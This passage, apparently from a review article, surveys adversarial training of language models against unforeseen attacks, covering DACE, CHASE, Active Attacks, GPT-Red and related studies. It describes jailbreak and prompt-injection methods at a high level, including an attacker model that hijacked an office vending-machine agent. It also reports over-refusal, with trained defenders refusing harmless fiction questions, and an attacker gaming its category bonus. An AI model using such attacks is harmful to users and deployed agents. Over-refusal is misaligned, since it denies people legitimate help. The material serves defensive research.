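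In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested methods that don't use a grid. These methods put similar prompts into groups, called species, and use the groups to decide which prompts to alter next. Groups can form, grow and merge during the search, so nobody has to name them.

Someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Shelar and Desell sorted the same 3,139 prompts using two measures. One compared the prompts' general meaning, and the other tested whether two prompts logically imply each other. With one grouping method, the first measure produced 167 groups, in which 1.7% of the members were off-topic. The second produced 10 groups, one of which covered a mixture of topics and contained 96% of the grouped prompts.

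Full searches with these two settings then found equally strong attacks, with a median score of 0.80 for the best 50 prompts under both. A typical search ended with 55 groups under the first measure and 2 under the second, where many of the strongest prompts were variants of a few starting prompts. The best prompts also became more alike as the search went on, under every setting Shelar and Desell tried.

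Removing the grid therefore removes the fixed list, but also the fixed total needed to calculate a coverage percentage. The number of groups is a poor substitute for that total because it depends on how similarity is measured. All the searches also started from the same 50 prompts, drawn from four existing collections of harmful questions, so people's earlier ideas of what counts as harmful still influenced the starting point.

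## DACE: attacker and defender trained together on 120 attack categories

Rainbow Teaming searched its grid for attacks on a fixed model, and the researchers then trained that model once on the results. *DACE* (Diversity-Driven Adversarial Co-Evolution; Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar grid during training, as an attacking model and a defending model learn from each other. By the end of training, the method had stored successful attacks in all 120 of its categories, so its results can show how much covering a full list helps against attacks that are not on it.

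### Training both sides at once

In this kind of training, an attacker language model rewrites harmful requests to get them past a defender model. A judge model scores the defender's responses, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them. Without this second task, the defender could win by refusing everything.

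*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The paper proves that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, as the judge defines safety. The defender can always respond safely by refusing. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be in equilibrium. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the two roles to separate models, because opposing goals can pull one model's parameters in conflicting directions. It also proves a slightly stronger guarantee.

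Both guarantees cover every possible attack, named or unnamed. But like PAIRED's, they hold only at equilibrium, which training reaches only if the attacker can find any prompt that still works. In practice, attackers search much more narrowly.

### Strategy collapse and forgetting

Yu and colleagues designed DACE to prevent two failures. The first is strategy collapse, in which the attacker settles on a few tricks that work. They measure the variety of attacks with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attacks in category i. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of categories gives 1 if the attacks are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one category. The attacker counts as collapsed if the result is below a chosen threshold.

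Liu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker used a single tactic, out of 35 known ones, in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when the defender trained too. Training both sides does not always prevent the problem. Yu and colleagues tried MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. Its success rate was 43.9% halfway through training but 14.3% at the end, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. DACE's attacker ended at 67.7%.

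The second failure is forgetting, where the defender becomes vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to resist. For attacks that worked at an earlier step t₀, Yu and colleagues define it as the average change in their success rate by a later step t:

F(t₀, t) = average of [success rate at t − success rate at t₀]

This definition misses some forgetting. If an attack works 60% of the time when the attacker finds it, 5% after the defender has practised, and 50% later, F is −10 percentage points. That doesn't count as forgetting, although the defender has lost most of what it learned. The experiments use a simpler measure, the success rate of old attacks against the final defender.

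### Rewarding attacks in sparse cells

DACE's grid combines 12 kinds of harm from the taxonomy of the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 with Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles. The attacker first learns from about 40,000 examples that another language model wrote. It then chooses a cell for each request, names the cell, and writes an attack that fits it.

Besides the reward for beating the defender, the attacker earns a bonus for making the stored collection of successful attacks more even:

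bonus = (H with the new attack − H without it) / (largest gain possible from any cell)

If the result is negative, the bonus is zero. Suppose a grid of three cells holds 6, 3 and 1 attacks. Another attack in the third cell raises the entropy most and earns a bonus of 1. One in the second cell earns 0.19, and one in the first earns nothing because it makes the collection less even. A single attack hardly changes the entropy of a collection of thousands, so dividing the change by the largest possible gain keeps the bonus from shrinking as the collection grows. Attacks that fail earn half the bonus, so the attacker is still rewarded for trying difficult cells.

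The attacker could cheat by naming an empty cell and writing an attack that belongs elsewhere. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier label 4,000 attacks from the end of training. It agreed with the attacker on both harm and style 95.3% of the time, and the attacks they disagreed on had not earned larger bonuses than the others.

Yu and colleagues point out that the grid limits which attacks earn a bonus, not what the attacker can write. A successful attack that fits no cell can still enter the collection and train the defender. But the attacker's instructions tell it to choose one of the ten styles, and its first training examples all use one of them, so little encourages it to produce an eleventh.

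### Replaying attacks that may still work

To prevent forgetting, DACE keeps a pool of up to 4,000 successful attacks and mixes some of them into the defender's training. For each attack, it counts the tests in which the attack succeeded, s, and those in which it failed, f. A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0. The replay works as follows:

1. At the start of each round, multiply all the counts by 0.9, so that old evidence matters less.
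2. Before each training step, draw a random number for every stored attack from the distribution described below.
3. Train the defender on the 32 attacks with the highest draws, together with 64 new ones.
4. Have the defender respond four times to each replayed attack. If any response is unsafe, add 1 to s. Otherwise, add 1 to f.
5. Remove an attack if its estimated threat is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2.

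The random numbers come from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is, given the evidence so far:

threat ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

| Stored attack | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a draw above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 51% |
| One success in two tests | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 22% |
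| Ten successes in twenty tests | Beta(11, 11) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3% |
| The same, after five rounds without a replay | Beta(6.9, 6.9) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 6% |

One success in two attempts and ten in twenty give the same mean, but the first is much weaker evidence. An attack with one success in two might work nearly every time, so its random draw in DACE is above 0.7 about eight times as often. Choosing by such draws is called Thompson sampling. The shrinking counts make an estimate less certain the longer an attack goes untested, which serves the same purpose as the staleness term in Prioritized Level Replay.

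DACE can remove a new attack from the pool after two safe tests in the same round. A test counts as safe if all four responses are safe. The first safe test lowers the attack's mean from 0.67 to 0.50, and the second lowers it to 0.40, which is low enough for removal. If an attack still works one time in ten, the chance that all eight responses are safe is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the pool can lose attacks that are still dangerous.

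Long histories must also be rare. Ten rounds of 15 defender steps, with 32 replays per step, make 4,800 replays, little more than one for each place in a full pool. The ability to distinguish one success in two attempts from ten in twenty may therefore rarely have mattered in these experiments.

An earlier system, Safety Self-Play, uses a fixed formula instead of random draws. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, have a judge score each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and convert the score into a reward r = (5 − score)/4. An attack's priority for replay is

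priority = (1 − r) + √2 × √(ln N / (n + 1))

where N is the number of stored attacks and n is how often the system has replayed this one. With 80 stored attacks, about the number at which the pool levelled off, an attack that last scored 4 has a priority of 2.46 after two replays and 1.40 after twenty. Yu and colleagues criticise this system for treating attacks with few and many tests alike, but that is true only of the stored reward r. The second term does distinguish them.

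The larger difference is how quickly Safety Self-Play discards attacks. Each new reward overwrites the previous one, and an attack leaves the pool as soon as r reaches 0.5. An attack that works half the time would leave after its first safe response, so it could not build up either history in the table. A score of 3 also gives r = 0.5, so the system discards the attack as solved, even though Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 as a successful attack in their own tests.

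Choosing what to replay mattered in Safety Self-Play. One test used TAP, an attack that searches a branching tree of rewrites, against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. TAP succeeded 1.4% of the time with the full system, 4.2% with random replay and 5.2% without replay. Yu and colleagues did not try this formula inside DACE, so nobody knows whether the Beta estimate works better.

### From familiar attacks to unfamiliar ones

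DACE's defender did well against the attackers it had trained with. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders from each stage of training against attackers from earlier rounds, the attack success rate never exceeded 1.9%. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in tests that are less like the training.

| Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
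| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| Multi-turn attacks (X-Teaming) | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

WildJailbreak is the easiest kind of test because the harmful requests used in training came from another part of the same collection. The DACE defender passed it and remained helpful, answering 99.4% of harmless requests worded to look like attacks.

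PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo are attack methods that were not used in training. Each searches for prompts that work on the model under test, and AutoDAN-Turbo also builds a library of strategies. DACE's gain extended to all three, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 137 of 320 harmful requests, even though DACE's pool covered the whole grid. The methods may also overlap with the training, since Yu and colleagues think they use combinations of tricks similar to those that DACE's attacker found late in training.

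The contrast between 1.9% and 42.8% resembles KataGo's results after nine rounds of defence. Yu and colleagues did not train new attackers against the finished defender, as the Go researchers did, so a more determined attacker might do better than AutoDAN-Turbo.

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several messages. The grid describes single messages, so it has no cell for this style, although the harms are familiar. X-Teaming makes ten plans for each of 158 requests and succeeds on a request if any plan works. It succeeded on 150 requests before training and 125 after DACE. The share of individual plans that worked fell from 50.7% to 37.5%. Training on single messages therefore gave some protection against a style the grid leaves out, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded on about four in five requests. DACE's lead over MAGIC is only ten requests, which could be chance.

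These percentages also depend on how the test is set up. Liu and colleagues reported that Self-RedTeam lowered X-Teaming's success rate on the same model from 88% to 80%, while Wen and colleagues measured a drop from 94.9% to 89.9%.

### How much of the grid the attacks used

Every cell in the final pool held at least one successful attack, but one attack is enough to count as coverage. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 106 of the 120 cells and MAGIC's used 55, but DACE's used many of its cells only occasionally. Their entropies were therefore much closer, at 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to using 32 and 29 cells equally. The final pool was more even, equivalent to 74 equally filled cells.

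The comparison also favours DACE because it uses DACE's own grid. Yu and colleagues used a classifier to sort MAGIC's attacks into the grid's cells and left out any that fitted none. Wen and colleagues describe an attack in which MAGIC's attacker combined role play with a translation into French. Translation is not among the grid's ten styles, so that kind of variety adds nothing to MAGIC's coverage.

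### What coverage and replay each contribute

Yu and colleagues also trained versions of the method without some of its parts. All four versions below use the grid. For the last column, they stored 4,000 attacks about a third of the way through training and measured their success rate against the final defender.

| Version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Cells covered at the end | Early attacks that still succeed |
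|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage bonus and replay | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |
| Replay only | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| Coverage bonus only | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
| Neither | 19.3% | Not listed | Not listed |

Each part mainly prevents the failure it was designed for. The attacker stayed within about a third of the grid when the bonus was removed, and early attacks succeeded more than three times as often without replay.

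Replay and the bonus also seem to strengthen each other. Compared with the version that has neither, replay alone lowers the WildJailbreak success rate by 4.3 points and the bonus alone by 3.3, while both together lower it by 12.5. This makes sense if replay is most useful when the pool is varied. Because of this interaction, the reduction attributed to each part depends on the order in which the researchers add them. Yu and colleagues start from MAGIC and attribute 2.0 points to replay, 2.8 to the grid and 8.2 to the bonus. Adding replay last would raise its share to 9.2 points.

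Each version had only one training run. Three runs of MAGIC gave results between 18.1% and 21.2%, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The full method averaged 6.9% over three runs, a lead much larger than that.

MAGIC's 19.8% is also not hard to beat on this test alone. Wen and colleagues got 12.7% by training the defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker, and 8.0% with an attacker that had no preparatory training. But those defenders answered only 49.6% and 87.6% of harmless requests disguised as attacks, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC. DACE beat all three on both measures.

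None of these ablation experiments used AutoDAN-Turbo or multi-turn attacks. They show that coverage and replay help against ready-made attacks, but not whether either produced the gains against unfamiliar attacks.

### Judges, copied results and missing categories

The same judge, Qwen3Guard, supplied the rewards during DACE's training and scored the WildJailbreak results. Yu and colleagues therefore had two other judges score the same defenders:

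| Judge | Before training | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

DACE's attack success rate is nearly four times as high under the independent judges, and its lead over MAGIC varies from 21 points to half a point. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are not near zero under these judges, and base their case on the ranking. DACE did better than MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons across six tests, two models and the two independent judges. It is still uncertain how large its advantage is on ready-made attacks, and how much coverage and replay contribute, since their effects were measured only with Qwen3Guard.

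When GPT-4o replaces Qwen3Guard as the judge, the success rate of plain harmful requests against DACE's defender rises from 0.9% to 12.2%. The defender may have learned which responses Qwen3Guard accepts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rate for Self-RedTeam, which trained mainly with WildGuard, also rises, from 4.7% to 19.4%. The results for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo avoid this problem because GPT-4o judged them all.

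Yu and colleagues copied the baseline results for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC from Wen and colleagues instead of retraining those defenders. They reran MAGIC as a check, and its scores on the ready-made tests came within 0.75 points of the published ones. The check did not include AutoDAN-Turbo or multi-turn attacks, so each comparison on the most demanding tests is between one new run and one from an earlier paper.

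Finally, the full coverage applies to a list that the researchers had shortened. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories of harm, which would make a grid of 140 cells rather than DACE's 120. Yu and colleagues removed the abuse of code interpreters because their defender cannot run code. That is reasonable for this experiment, but the omission would matter if someone connected the model to a code interpreter. They removed sexual content because the judge too often classified harmless prompts in that category as unsafe, which would have made the bonus there unreliable. That threat still exists, but the attacker earns no coverage bonus for finding such attacks, and the paper gives no separate results for them.

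## Choosing attacks by difficulty, or finding them without a list

Before DACE's training began, someone had to decide which kinds of harm its grid would contain. Developers can avoid sorting attacks into categories if they rank prompts by difficulty or train an attacker that is free to use whatever works. But a ranking covers only the prompts in a collection, and an attacker is trained to find only responses that its reward scores as harmful.

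### The hardest half against a random half

Difficulty rankings allow a clean test of targeting, because researchers can compare the top of the ranking with a random sample of the same prompts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, made this comparison on two small Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters:

1. Take 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak.
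2. Have the model respond 64 times to each, and let three judge models vote on every response. The share of harmful responses is the prompt's difficulty.
3. Drop the prompts that never work, which teach nothing, and the few that always work, which leave no safe response to imitate.
4. Pair each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe responses.
5. Train one copy of the model on the hardest half of these pairs and another on a random half.

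They also trained mixed versions, in which harmful prompts alternate with harmless ones that look like attacks, such as a role play with an innocent request. The table gives the results on new WildJailbreak prompts.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, 8B | Harmless lookalikes refused, 8B | Attacks that succeed, 3B | Harmless lookalikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
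| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without harmless prompts in the training data, models trained on either half learned to refuse almost anything that looked like an attack, and choosing attacks by difficulty made no clear difference. With harmless prompts mixed in, training on the hardest half lowered the share of attacks that got through by about three percentage points compared with the other half, but raised the share of harmless lookalikes refused by 14 to 19 points.

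So targeting may only have made the models more cautious, which a developer could also achieve by mixing in fewer harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues did not vary the share of harmless prompts, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. If the trade-off follows a straight line between the two random versions, a version that let through as many attacks as the mixed hardest-half version would refuse about 58% of the lookalikes on the larger model and 75% on the smaller one. The mixed hardest-half version actually refused 49% and 66%. This hints at a real advantage for targeting, although the true trade-off may be curved, and each version was trained only once.

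The random half was also partly targeted, because the researchers had already removed the prompts that never worked, which on the larger model were 2,607 of the 5,000. The experiment therefore measures what a finer ranking adds to a coarse filter, not what targeting adds to domain randomisation. Most of the prompts in the easier half were also very easy to resist. On the larger model, 76% of them had worked in at most three of 64 attempts.

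All the tests used ready-made prompts. On disguised requests from a different collection, WildGuardMix, the attack success rate against the larger model fell from 3.2% before training to 2.9% after mixed training on the hardest half. The rate against the smaller model fell more, from 6.5% to 1.8%.

### Starting with the easy examples

Difficulty can also determine the order of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* introduces a method of this kind called Staged-Competence. Its training data are harmful requests, each with one safe and one unsafe response, and training makes the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one. To score a request, the method first lets the untrained model answer it, then compares that answer with the two given responses:

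margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

An example with a large margin is easy, because the model already answers it safely. The method sorts the examples from easy to hard and splits them into three stages. Within each stage, it starts with the easiest examples and gradually adds harder ones.

This schedule gives the hardest examples the least practice. Rank the examples within a stage from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and let τ be the share of the stage that has passed. The method draws its training batches from examples with a rank of up to about √τ. An example of rank d therefore becomes available at τ = d², and from then on its chance of selection is proportional to 1/√τ. If the draws are even, its total practice, relative to the average, is

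∫ from d² to 1 of (1/√τ) dτ × 1/2 × 2 = 2(1 − d)

Within each stage, Staged-Competence gives the easiest example twice the average amount of training and the hardest almost none, which is the opposite of what a weakness-driven curriculum does.

Across three models and three benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses was 9.9% with the easy-first curriculum, compared with 23.5% when the same data was used in random order. A fixed easy-to-hard order alone, with equal practice on every example, lowered the share by only about 4 percentage points. Gradually adding harder examples alone lowered it by 9.7 points, so the extra practice on easy examples may matter more than the order. None of the methods tested began with the hardest examples, which would have been the most direct comparison.

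A simple classifier could tell the benchmark requests from the training data almost perfectly. Kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the benchmark requests. On these, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with 16.5% to 4.4% on the better-covered kinds. The proportional drops were nearly equal, at 75% and 73%, although the paper emphasises the larger percentage-point drop where coverage is thin. Every kind of harm had at least some training examples, so these results don't show what happens when a kind is missing entirely.

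The gains extended to jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Across five methods, attacks succeeded 20.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% for random order. An automated search aimed at each trained model succeeded 5.8% of the time on one of the three models, down from 38.3%. One model showed no clear improvement against PAIR.

These experiments began with models whose safety training other developers had deliberately removed. When the researchers started from the original versions, there were few harmful responses left to prevent. Staged-Competence lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by up to three points. It caused almost no refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe, but XSTest lacks the long, attack-like prompts that Gupta and colleagues' models refused.

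### CHASE: an attacker without templates

Ranking a collection of attacks cannot produce one that is missing from it. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues try to find new attacks by training a language model to discover its own methods. They instruct the model to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its intent. The instructions include no example attacks or hints about how to get past a refusal, although the model's original training text probably included material about jailbreaks.

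The attacker's reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = bypass × intent

The bypass score is zero if the defender refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the response is. The intent score measures whether the response delivers what was originally requested. Multiplying the two prevents the attacker from scoring well by simply turning a dangerous request into a harmless one. Such a change might get a bypass score of 0.9 and an intent score of 0.1, which average 0.5 but have a product of only 0.09.

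Markasserithodi and colleagues then trained a defender, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had worked. They first rewarded refusals with reinforcement learning, after which the model refused 48% of the rewrites. They then trained it to imitate its best refusals, along with helpful responses to ordinary requests.

The tests used five attack methods that had played no part in the training. Harmfulness was scored with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0 and a fully specific and convincing harmful response 1. The mean score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272.

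They also trained a control defender the same way, but only on attacks produced by PAIR. The scores in the table are averages over two sets of harmful requests.

| Attack method | Before training | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained with CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP (branching search) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
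| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Mean** | **0.48** | **0.34** | **0.27** |

The control's mean looks better because it includes the result on PAIR, the only method the control had trained against. On the other four methods, the average score fell by 9% for the control and 51% for CHASE.

This is strong evidence that practice on one family of attacks is too narrow. It is weaker evidence for finding attacks without a list, because a written collection covering several families might have done as well as CHASE. PAIR's attacks all come from one method, so the control cannot rule out the explanation that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work, although Markasserithodi and colleagues present it as doing so. Ruling that out would require a control trained on a varied set.

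### Where CHASE's protection was weakest

CHASE made only a small gain against PAIR, which reacts to each refusal by trying something else. On one of the two sets of requests, the defender refused 11% of PAIR's attempts both before and after training, and the harmfulness score fell by 20% only because the responses became less specific and convincing. Yet none of the ready-made PAIR prompts from a public benchmark succeeded. As with Rainbow Teaming, resistance to stored prompts poorly predicted resistance to a live search.

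Translating requests into languages with little training text became more effective on one set of requests. The score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and refusals fell from 92% to 77%. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the responses too poor to help an attacker, and think the score rose because training slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages. The control defender showed a similar rise, so CHASE's choice of attacks is probably not the cause.

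The defender also became wary of fiction. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but it answered only 44% of the harmless questions in XSTest:

| Kind of harmless question | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Violence in games and fiction | 8% |

The defender's rating on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with most of the loss in subjects that need reasoning. Markasserithodi and colleagues call its refusals of fiction a strength, because most jailbreaks in circulation use pretence or role play. But they acknowledge that it responds to how a request is framed rather than to what the user wants.

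That admission weakens the case for a general skill. TAP, AutoDAN and PAP use different search procedures, but their prompts can all contain invented scenarios. A defender that refuses prompts with invented scenarios would resist all three without judging the purpose of any request. It would gain nothing against attacks without that cue, such as translation.

Further rounds of training reduced the mean harmfulness score to 0.115 after the third round, 76% below its starting point. PAIR still got past the defender's refusals in more than half of its attempts. The figures for refused fiction come from the first round only.

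In CHASE, the attacker can vary only its method of attack. The harmful requests come from fixed datasets, so nothing in training leads the attacker to look for kinds of harm that those datasets leave out. The paper is also inconsistent about its training data. One appendix says that all 1,000 training requests came from BeaverTails, while another also lists JailbreakBench, which supplied half of the test requests. If the second is right, the defender may have trained on some of the test requests.

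### Making the attacker look elsewhere

An attacker that can write anything still tends to repeat whatever works. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the defender during the search. Its attacker writes prompts from scratch, so it needs no list of harmful requests. The attacker's reward r is the probability a safety classifier assigns to the defender's response being harmful.

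The attacker learns to produce each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where p(x) measures how natural the prompt is and β controls how strongly the attacker prefers high rewards. This formula should encourage variety, since every prompt with some reward has some chance of appearing. But suppose β is 0.1 and two equally natural prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. The first is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second, so the attacker will rarely try the second. If the defender learns to refuse the first and its reward drops to 0.1, the second becomes 55 times as likely as the first.

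Active Attacks brings about this change on purpose:

1. Train the attacker against the current defender, and store the prompts that work.
2. Train the defender to refuse all the stored prompts.
3. Reset the attacker to its original state, so that it does not cling to old methods.
4. Repeat for about five rounds, after which the variety of attacks stops growing.
5. Train the final defender on 1,024 prompts that reflect all the rounds.

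The extra defender training added only 6% to the running time. To measure its benefit, Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with an ordinary attacker, which was of the same kind but worked against an unchanging defender. Averaged over four small models, defenders trained with the ordinary attacker blocked 72% of the prompts from Active Attacks, while defenders trained with Active Attacks blocked 99.8% of the ordinary attacker's prompts. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of more than 400 times, is the ratio of 31.28% to 0.07% on a single model, and it is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero.

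Training on prompts found on a model with 1.5 billion parameters also protected other models with up to 70 billion, each of which then blocked at least 97% of the attacks in the test. But in all these comparisons, the attackers had trained before the final defender existed. Active Attacks gives a reason to test with a newer attacker, because each reset attacker in its search found prompts that worked on a defender that had just learned to refuse the earlier ones.

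The classifier also determines what counts as an attack, so its mistakes enter the training. One of the successful attacks listed in the paper asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier flagged as specialised advice. Training on that prompt teaches a model to refuse an ordinary medical question and counts the refusal as a successful defence. Yun and colleagues checked the defender on six tests of general ability, but none measures how often it refuses harmless questions.

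Even with no list of requests or methods, the search on one model produced attacks in only six of the classifier's eleven categories of harm. The search was not rewarded for finding harms that the classifier doesn't recognise. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that most automated attackers depend on such classifiers, whose training data contain few examples of threats like leaking data through software tools. Their attacker instead takes a goal that someone has to think of and write in plain language. Training also made it better at pursuing goals that the researchers had left out.

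### Learning from ten papers, then going further

A free search can also start from known attacks. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), Wang, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. Another language model, the attacker, used these strategies to try to make a target model comply with about 4,000 illegal requests from a fixed dataset. When an attempt failed, the attacker analysed the failure and proposed a revised or new strategy in words. It also trained on its successful attempts.

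The defender was a model its developers had already hardened against attacks. After each of two rounds, Wang and colleagues trained it to refuse the attack prompts that had succeeded, and included ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. The table shows attack success rates for three kinds of test.

| Test | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known method that hides requests in code | 68.5% | 0% | 0% |
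| Strategies from the trained attacker | 73% | 4%, then 9% after the attacker retrained | 7% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack, which was not in the ten papers | 100% | 96% | 38% |

The first row resembles the fifth category in the invented example at the start. The model was seriously vulnerable to requests hidden in code, but the weakness no longer appeared in the test once training covered that method.

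The second row is more encouraging than the Go results. Even after training against the improved defender, the attacker succeeded on only 9 of 100 new requests, with eight attempts at each. But the search was small, with at most five cycles of attempts and revisions, and no attacker trained against the final defender. The defender had become much better at resisting role play in particular. Fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round and under 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and hypothetical questions became more common.

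Simple Adaptive Attack is the main evidence about new methods. Wang and colleagues also tested four others from outside the ten papers, but three never worked on the original defender and the fourth worked less than 4% of the time, so there was little to improve. Simple Adaptive Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 38%, mostly in the second round, which suggests that the first round's near-perfect results on known methods were a poor guide to how well the defender would resist this one.

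The starting figure of 100% also depends on the judge. A simple rule-based check counted all of these attacks as successes, but a language model judged that the original defender had resisted most of them. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from changes to responses that were never very harmful.

Wang and colleagues also tested a model hardened by latent adversarial training, the method Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go, against two attacks unfamiliar to the model. Simple Adaptive Attack never worked, but strategies from the final attacker, which had not trained against this model, succeeded on 60% of requests.

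### Attacks found automatically at OpenAI

OpenAI was already using an attacking model to protect its Atlas browser in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger version, also trained on prompt injection. In the research paper of the same name, Wallace (2026) calls this model's training run the largest documented one devoted to language model safety.

GPT‑Red trained alongside a varied group of defenders. It earned a reward for each successful attack, while the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Training against many defenders should make specialising in one model's flaw less useful to GPT‑Red.

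GPT‑Red's skill carried over to new settings. In scenarios it had not trained on, it found a working attack on an older model, GPT‑5.1, in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also took over a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It changed a price, ordered an expensive item for resale at 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

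OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, and reports three results for the defence:

- GPT‑5.6 Sol, a version of the trained model, failed on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections.
- On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.
- An early version of GPT‑Red had found a new class of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. Its success rate was above 95% on GPT‑5.1 and is below 10% on GPT‑5.6 Sol.

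The third result shows how free discovery can find a class of attack, and training can then reduce it, without anyone having to list it first. But once found, the class was no longer an unseen threat, so the improvement doesn't show how GPT‑5.6 would handle the next unseen class.

The 0.05% figure has the same limit as KataGo's good results against its old opponents. The evaluation used new scenarios, but the attacker was GPT‑Red, which had finished its own training by then and whose attacks GPT‑5.6 had trained on. The announcement reports no test of the finished GPT‑5.6 against a new attacker trained against it. Wallace expects more robust models to help train stronger attackers, which suggests that weaknesses remain for those attackers to find.

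OpenAI says that GPT‑5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for this. OpenAI also says that each training scenario specifies what GPT‑Red can control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT‑Red can try any wording within those rules, but it gets no reward for causing a kind of failure that no scenario defines.

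## Harms and failures left out of training

The most direct way to find out whether training protects against an unlisted threat is to leave one category off the list during training and test on it afterward. The tester knows what is missing and can compare the result with that of a model trained on the full list.

### Four topics removed from a classifier's training

Many developers screen requests to a chatbot with a guardrail, a separate and usually smaller model that flags the unsafe ones. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guardrail called LEG, which also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. WildGuardMix, one of its training datasets, sorts unsafe prompts into more than a dozen topics. Islam and Surdeanu picked four at random, deleted every training prompt on those topics, and trained the classifier again.

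| Topic left out | F1, full training | F1, topic left out | Unsafe prompts caught, full training | Unsafe prompts caught, topic left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |

The F1 score combines r, the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags, with the share of flagged prompts that are actually unsafe. WildGuardMix gives topic labels only to unsafe prompts. If each topic's test contains only unsafe prompts, every flag is correct and F1 = 2r/(1 + r). The last two columns use this formula to calculate r from F1.

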